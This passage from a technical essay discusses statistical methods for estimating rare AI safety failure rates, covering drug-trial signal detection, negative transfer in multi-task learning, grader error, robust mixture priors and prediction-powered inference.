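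For side effect $j$ in body system $b$, let $c_{bj}$ be its rate among untreated patients and $t_{bj}$ its rate among treated ones. The model, as Carragher (2015) sets it out in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, works with log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{c_{bj}}{1-c_{bj}} = \gamma_{bj}, \qquad \ln\frac{t_{bj}}{1-t_{bj}} = \gamma_{bj} + \theta_{bj}$$

The background level $\gamma_{bj}$ comes from a normal distribution for the body system. The drug's effect, $\theta_{bj}$, is exactly zero with probability $\pi_b$ and otherwise comes from another normal distribution, with mean $\mu_b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The values of $\pi_b$, $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ have distributions of their own, so data from one body system affect the estimates for the others. This model estimates the change that the drug causes as well as the rate, while a beta-binomial model estimates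 only the rate.

Consider an invented vaccine trial with 450 children in each group. A rash appears in 13 vaccinated children and 4 of the others, so the odds of a rash are 3.3 times as high with the vaccine. The log of that ratio is 1.2, with a standard error of 0.58, which is barely significant in a test without any correction. The model's estimate also depends on the other skin reactions. The values for the body system below are chosen by hand, but the full model would estimate them from the trial.

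| Other skin reactions | $\pi_b$ | $\mu_b$ | $\sigma_b$ | Probability that the vaccine affects rashes | Estimated odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly more common with the vaccine | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 96% | about 2.4 |
| Mostly unchanged | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 18% | about 1.1 |

The same 17 rashes count as a near-certain side effect in one case and as probable chance in the other. The model avoids false alarms by shrinking a large difference towards zero when it appears among much smaller ones. The review *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data* describes the same behaviour. But if the vaccine causes rashes and no other skin reaction, the model will probably miss the effect.

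### Missed signals and false alarms

Carragher compared the model with seven other methods on simulated trials with 45 kinds of side effect across eight body systems. The treatment raised the rate of nine of the side effects. The table shows some of the results for 500 trials with 450 patients in each group. Together, these trials contained 4,500 real effects.

| Method | Real effects missed | False alarms |
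|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, no correction | 126 | 682 |
| Bonferroni (a much stricter threshold for each test) | 1,242 | 12 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (limits the share of false alarms, ignores body systems) | 478 | 114 |
| Double false discovery rate (uses body systems) | 183 | 72 |
| Berry and Berry | 197 | 9 |
| Berry and Berry, without the chance of exactly zero effect | 8 | 582 |

The double false discovery rate method is a simpler way to use the grouping. According to the slides *JSM 2017 type 1 error control* (2017), it first picks out body systems that show signs of harm, then tests the side effects within them. It missed slightly fewer real effects than Berry and Berry's model but gave eight times as many false alarms. With 1,100 patients per group, Berry and Berry's model missed two effects in 500 trials and gave five false alarms.

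Which version is best depends on how serious a miss would be. The version that left out the chance of exactly zero effect missed almost nothing and gave slightly more than one false alarm per trial. An evaluator looking for grave failures might well accept that. Carragher warns that the threshold for raising an alarm, a probability of 95%, was arbitrary and that a different one would change the results.

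The simulation also favoured methods that group side effects by body system. Seven of the nine real effects made up one entire system, and the other two were in a system of four, so every real effect shared its system with at least one other. The methods differed less in other simulations, where side effects were independent. The side effects were also not rare by the standards of AI safety. Their background rates were roughly 5% to 12%, or at least 20 cases in a typical group of 450.

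### A fixed grouping and a fixed drug

Drug researchers can use existing groups of side effects instead of inventing new ones for each trial. Korea's reporting system, for example, uses an international list with four levels, from individual terms up to organ classes (*Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*). A statistician complains in a blog post that similar classes don't match the biology exactly (Realizations in Biostatistics, *Working on a drug safety project*, 2009). But the groups exist before the trial begins, so nobody can choose which side effects to group together after seeing the results.

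AI evaluators have no comparable list. They could agree on one, but its groups would need to contain failures that vary together, and the surveys of AI models give little reason to expect that the usual labels group failures this way. If evaluators choose the groups after testing, they can make an alarming failure rate look like noise by placing it among harmless ones.

A drug also stays the same from one trial to the next. *Discussion of "Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues"* (2012), a comment on a method for pooling trials, says, "Safety applies to the drug and not to the trial." Pooling several trials may therefore reveal a harm too rare to show up in one. AI developers, however, change the system with each release, sometimes by a lot. In Anthropic's simulated scenario, Mythos 5.1 did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5, so a rate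 pooled across the two would be inaccurate for both.

Evaluators could adapt the model by using the old release as the control and the new one as the treatment. Then $\gamma$ would describe the old release's failures and $\theta$ the change. This could work well for failures that occur in a few percent of runs. For a failure that neither release produces in testing, the counts contain almost no information about the change, so the estimate of $\theta$ would come almost entirely from the other failures in the group.

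Drug researchers often don't rely on borrowing for their rarest events either. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, a review of 18 methods, found two that discard events with extremely low rates before the analysis and one that merges rare events into broader categories. The review also describes a framework in which experts examine rare spontaneous reports individually.

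## How borrowed estimates mislead and how to check them

Drug researchers have good reason to be careful with their rarest events, because borrowed data can make an estimate less accurate than one made without it. Measuring this effect, called negative transfer, takes two results for the same target, one with the source data and one without. In *Multi-PLI*, a study of how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins, a network trained only on the dataset closest to the test compounds had a typical error of 1.476. A shared network trained on all the main datasets had an error of 1.648, about 12% more.

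The amount of negative transfer depends on what a model is compared with. *Model Merging* (2026), which covers ways of combining several models into one, counts an example as negative transfer if the combined model gets it wrong and at least one original model gets it right. Suppose two originals are each right 80% of the time, independently. At least one of them is then right on 96% of the examples. A combined model that is also right 80% of the time must get at least 16 of every 96 such examples wrong, a negative transfer rate of at least 17%, even though it is as accurate as each original.

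### Experiments on training tasks together

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on every combination of five vision tasks. They compared each two-task network with two single-task networks, each half its size, so both options used the same computing power. The table shows how edge detection changed when the network also learned to label the objects in an image.

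| Network | Training images | Change in edge detection |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.9 million | 35% worse |
| Large | 3.9 million | 28% better |
| Large | 200,000 | 22% worse |

In the large network, sharing made a task worse in 8 of 20 pairings when trained on all the images and in 12 of 20 when trained on a twentieth of them. Sharing therefore hurt more often when data were scarce, which is when people often expect it to help most. However, Standley and colleagues reduced the data for every task, while a safety evaluator lacks data mainly for the target. The gains and losses in the small network were almost uncorrelated with those in the large one (0.08), so evaluators should measure transfer on the encoder they will use.

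A test on metal alloys comes closer to the evaluator's situation. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained a shared network with 36,670 examples of electrical resistance, 560 of hardness and 588 of whether an alloy forms a glass-like solid. To offset this imbalance, Kang weighted the two scarce properties more than 60 times as heavily as resistance. The shared network explained 72% of the variation in hardness, compared with 83% for a separate network for hardness. A version of the shared network with learned links between the properties explained 69%.

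The linked version found 72% of the glass-like alloys instead of 62%, because it flagged more alloys. Its chance of ranking a random glass-like alloy above a random crystalline one fell slightly, from 92.3% to 91.2%, so it was no better at telling the two kinds apart. Kang used a single dataset and says the results need replication.

Other recent studies found little or no harm. *SM-GAT*, a network for finding diabetes drugs, scored higher than separate networks of the same design on three tasks, by 0.030, 0.026 and 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.002 lower on another task that had plenty of data. *On the Potential of Multi-Task Learning in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026), on forecasting the next steps in business processes, found that the choice of tasks to combine made little or no difference on most datasets. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that combining tasks will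 help or hurt.

### Whether similarity predicts transfer

Studies of languages disagree about which similarities between source and target categories help avoid negative transfer. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how training on one language affects another for every pair of 38 languages. A score of zero means that training on one language neither helps nor hurts the other. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for the rest, and pairs from the same language family also did better. Urdu and Pashto did worse with every partner.

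Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained small encoders on every pair of 83 languages. Bosnian, when paired with Croatian, was the only language that gained from a partner. A shared script again reduced the harm from pairing, but a shared language family or similar embeddings did not. One language could also harm another more than it was harmed in return. Some of the loss may come from less training on each language, since all the models trained for 10,000 steps and a two-language model presumably saw each language about half as often.

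Evaluators might instead look for sources that fail on the same examples as the target. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, tested this idea with advice instead of a shared encoder. They had a large model write a short advisory prompt, such as a reminder to check data types, based on cases where step-by-step reasoning changed whether a small model's answer was right. They then gave the prompt to a different small model and measured the change in its success rate.

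Across 228 such evaluations, the overlap between two models' failures barely predicted the gain from the transferred prompt (rank correlation 0.10, not statistically distinguishable from zero). The prompts fixed 21.3% of the failures that both models had made and 47.3% of those that only the receiving model had made. Two models may both fail on an example because it is hard, and then the first model's prompt is unlikely to contain the solution.

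Overlap is also symmetric, so it can't show whether transfer works better in one direction than the other. Prompts from the larger of two Gemma models raised the smaller one's success rate by 4.2 points on average, while prompts from the smaller model lowered the larger one's by 2.4. The study covers only four small models on coding tasks, and advisory prompts work differently from shared features, so it is indirect evidence about encoders. It is still a reason not to treat the correlations in safety surveys as a measure of how much one category's data will help another.

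### How the errors arise

**Conflicting gradients.** Training changes the encoder in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the summed loss. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the source and target losses, which point in the direction where each loss rises fastest. A step of size $\eta$ changes the target's loss by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_t\rVert^2 + g_s\cdot g_t\big)$$

If the source and target gradients point more than 90° apart, $g_s\cdot g_t$ is negative, and a long enough source gradient can make the target's loss rise. At 96°, for example, if the source gradient is 20 times as long as the target's, training on both raises the target's loss about as fast as training on the target alone would lower it.

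Kang blames conflicting gradients for the loss in hardness, but reports angles of 66° to 75°, at which a step for one property still slightly helps the other. Some steps probably did conflict, because removing the conflicting part of each gradient raised the explained variation to 85.5%. *HUMAID-NER* (2026), on tweets about disasters, infers a similar conflict without measuring gradients. Its classification score fell from 0.748 after three passes through the data to 0.734 after fifteen, while the training losses of both its tasks kept falling. A classifier trained alone can also get worse with too much training, so the lower score does not prove negative transfer, but it does show that falling training losses are no evidence that sharing works.

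Conflicts of this kind mainly damage the ranking, since the head's own constant still fits the target's observed failure rate.

The target may depend on a feature that the source categories don't use, as in the earlier example of concealment. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) divides a language model's internal signal for each kind of harm into a part common to all harms and a remainder. Strengthening the remainders affected refusals and which prompts the model classed as harmful, so the common part does not fully explain these behaviors. But strengthening most of the remainders also strengthened the common part in later layers, so the two parts interact.

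Even when the training data includes the target, sources with much more data can dominate the encoder. *TSEmbed* (2026) compared the weights from joint training with those from training on each task alone. The similarity was about 0.48 for a task with abundant data but about 0.10 for one with little.

**A grader with the same fault everywhere.** If an automatic grader misses half the failures in every category, all the measured rates are half the true ones. The categories remain consistent with each other, so comparing them cannot reveal the mistake. False alarms do more damage to rare categories. If a grader catches a share $s$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other transcripts, the measured rate is

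$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 0.1%, a category with a true rate of 1% has a measured rate of almost exactly 1%. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, false alarms far outnumber the real failures, so a grader that looks excellent on the source data is useless for the target.

A grader can also be least reliable where data are scarce. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measured the lowest rate of harmful images in the sexual category, and warns that detectors trained on few examples of a rare category may miss images that belong to it.

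**An interval can assume that the categories are related.** Suppose that other categories provide a prior centred on 1% and worth 1,000 prompts, and 5 of 100 prompts in the target category then produce failures. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 2.1%, well below the observed 5%. This interval allows for chance in the counts but not for the possibility that the target category is unrelated to the others.

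### Hiding a category with a known rate

An evaluator can test the whole method on a category that does not need it.

1. Pick a well-sampled category and calculate its failure rate from all its data.
2. Keep a random sample of its prompts, as many as the rare category has, and hide the other labels.
3. Retrain the encoder and refit every setting without the hidden labels.
4. Compare the borrowed estimate with the full count, and check whether it is closer than the raw rate from the small sample.
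5. Repeat with new random samples, then with every other well-sampled category.

The sample should match the rare category in both its number of examples and its share of the training data. *Beyond Scarcity* (2026) varied the two separately in image classifiers and found that they had opposite effects on how much retraining the encoder helps. The evaluator should also split the data so that near-copies of a prompt do not appear in both the training and test sets.

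Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2025), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, provide a template for varying the amounts of data. Their network predicts whether molecules affect 244 proteins, with a head for each protein. They train it on different amounts of data and fit a curve to its ranking score:

$$\text{score} = c - \exp(b - a_t n_t - a_s n_s)$$

Here $n_t$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of target and source examples, and $c$ is the best achievable score. The ratio $a_s/a_t$ is the number of target examples that one source example is worth. If it is 0.001, 100,000 source examples are worth 100 target examples. A negative ratio means negative transfer. The formula implies that enough source data would bring the score to $c$ with no target data. That is false if the sources lack a feature the target needs, so the curve is a poor basis for predictions beyond the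 amounts of data tested.

The number of well-sampled categories limits how much the test can prove. If the method works on all five hidden categories, and the five are a random sample, it could still fail on up to 45% of categories (the 95% upper bound). More samples from the same five categories would not reduce that figure. The rare category is also not a random draw. In the earlier six-category example, pooling would beat the raw rate on each of the five known categories, yet overestimate the sixth by a factor of about 900 if its true rate were 1 in 100,000. If the same grader labels everything, the test will also miss that grader's errors.

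### Reporting the estimate with and without borrowing

If a report gives both estimates, readers can see how much of the result comes from the other categories. In the six-category example, they would have seen that the borrowed estimate was three times the upper bound from the target's own data.

Both versions should use the same target data and the same kind of network, as in *SM-GAT*'s comparison. The number of training passes should also be tuned separately for each version, since a stopping point that suits the source categories may be too late for the target.

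One training run of each version is not enough to compare them. Over five runs from different random starts, the explained variation in hardness had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points for Kang's basic shared network and 0.9 for the separate one. A single lucky run of the shared network could have hidden most of its average loss of 11 points.

### A prior that can drop the borrowed data

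Drug trials often use a robust mixture prior, which allows for the possibility that the borrowed data are irrelevant:

$$f(p) = w\,f_{\text{borrowed}}(p) + (1-w)\,f_{\text{vague}}(p)$$

The weight $w$ is the probability, before testing, that the borrowed data apply. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026), for example, interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague part as a 20% chance of conflict. After testing, the weight becomes

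$$w' = \frac{w\,m_{\text{borrowed}}}{w\,m_{\text{borrowed}} + (1-w)\,m_{\text{vague}}}$$

where each $m$ is the probability that one part of the prior gave to the observed result. If the result was very unlikely under the borrowed part, its weight falls towards zero.

Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* with a trial of a drug for spinal arthritis. Eight earlier trials suggested that about 26% of patients improve on a placebo. The researchers give this estimate a weight of 0.75 and a flat prior the remaining 0.25, then imagine that four of six new placebo patients improve. That result has a probability of 4.3% under the earlier estimate and 14.3% under the flat prior, so the weight on the earlier estimate falls to 0.475. The 95% interval for the placebo improvement rate is then 20% to 87%. Without the flat prior it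 would be 19% to 44%, even though two thirds of the new patients improved.

The next table applies the method to the prior from the interval example, which is centred on 1% and carries as much information as 1,000 prompts. The borrowed part starts with a weight of 80%, and the vague part is flat from 0 to 1.

| Failures observed | Weight on the borrowed part afterwards | Estimate with the mixture | Estimate with the borrowed prior alone |
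|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 65% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 0 in 100 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 79% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 0 in 10,000 | almost 0% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

After five failures in 100 prompts, the mixture's 95% interval extends to about 10%, so it includes the observed rate of 5%. But the mixture responds slowly when the true rate is far below the borrowed one. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a test of 100 prompts will almost certainly find no failures, which raises the weight on the misleading borrowed data from 80% to 99%.

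The flat prior causes this problem. It puts only 1% probability on rates below 1%, so a clean record is even less likely under the vague part than under the borrowed one. If the vague part instead spreads its probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate, from 1 in a million to 1, the same clean record lowers the borrowed weight to 71%. For rare failures, the choice of vague part can matter as much as the choice of $w$. Neuenschwander and colleagues prove that treating $w$ as uncertain makes no difference for a single category, because only the average of $w$ matters.

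Dropping the borrowed data does not produce a good estimate either. The 0.01% in the last row is what the flat prior gives after 10,000 prompts without a failure. It is still ten times too high if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

### Correcting predictions with a random labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference uses trusted labels to correct predictions from any source. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to get valid confidence intervals this way without any assumptions about the system that makes the predictions. CollabEval's correction works on the same principle. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

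$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g(W_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(Z_j - \lambda\, g(W_j)\big)$$

There are $U$ transcripts without trusted labels and $L$ with them. For transcript $j$, $Z_j$ is 1 if a human reviewer finds a failure and 0 otherwise, and $g(W_j)$ is the prediction. $\lambda$ is the weight given to the predictions. For any fixed $\lambda$, the predictions in the two sums cancel on average, however biased they are, so the estimate averages to the true rate.

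Good predictions make the estimate more precise. With very many unlabelled transcripts and the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and labels. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of other transcripts, and human reviewers label 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts.

| True failure rate | Reduction in variance | Ordinary labels needed for the same precision |
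|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,300 |
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 2,003 |

At the lowest rate, nearly everything the grader flags is a false alarm, so its predictions hardly help. The 2,000 labels can still show that the true rate is far below the grader's biased estimate of 0.5%. But there is a 98% chance that they contain no failures, so they are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million.

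The labelled sample has to be random. If reviewers check only flagged transcripts, they will never find the failures that the grader misses.

### An alarm for a pooled estimate that is too low

The most dangerous mistake is a pooled estimate well below the true rate. An evaluator can guard against it by deciding how many failures would discredit the estimate, then running fresh trials of the target category.

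Suppose the pooled estimate is 1%, and the evaluator will reject it if four or more of 100 trials fail. If the estimate is right, the evaluator has about a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the true rate is 5%, the evaluator will reject the estimate about 74% of the time and keep an estimate that is five times too low the other 26%. If both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing fewer than four failures would still leave a 21% chance that the true rate is 5%.

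Smaller errors take more trials to detect. If the true rate is 2%, the evaluator needs about 900 trials, with the alarm set at 16 failures, to have roughly the same chances of a correct alarm and a false alarm as when the true rate is 5%. Testing more categories also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31% even if every estimate is correct.

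The check needs proportionally more trials as the rates fall. If the estimate is 0.01% and the true rate is 0.05%, both a hundred times lower than in the first example, the same check takes 10,000 trials. With only 100 trials, even an alarm triggered by a single failure would detect the error just 5% of the time. For an estimate of 1 in 100,000, detecting a fivefold error about three times in four takes 100,000 trials. If each trial is a ten-hour agent run, that is about 114 years of running time.
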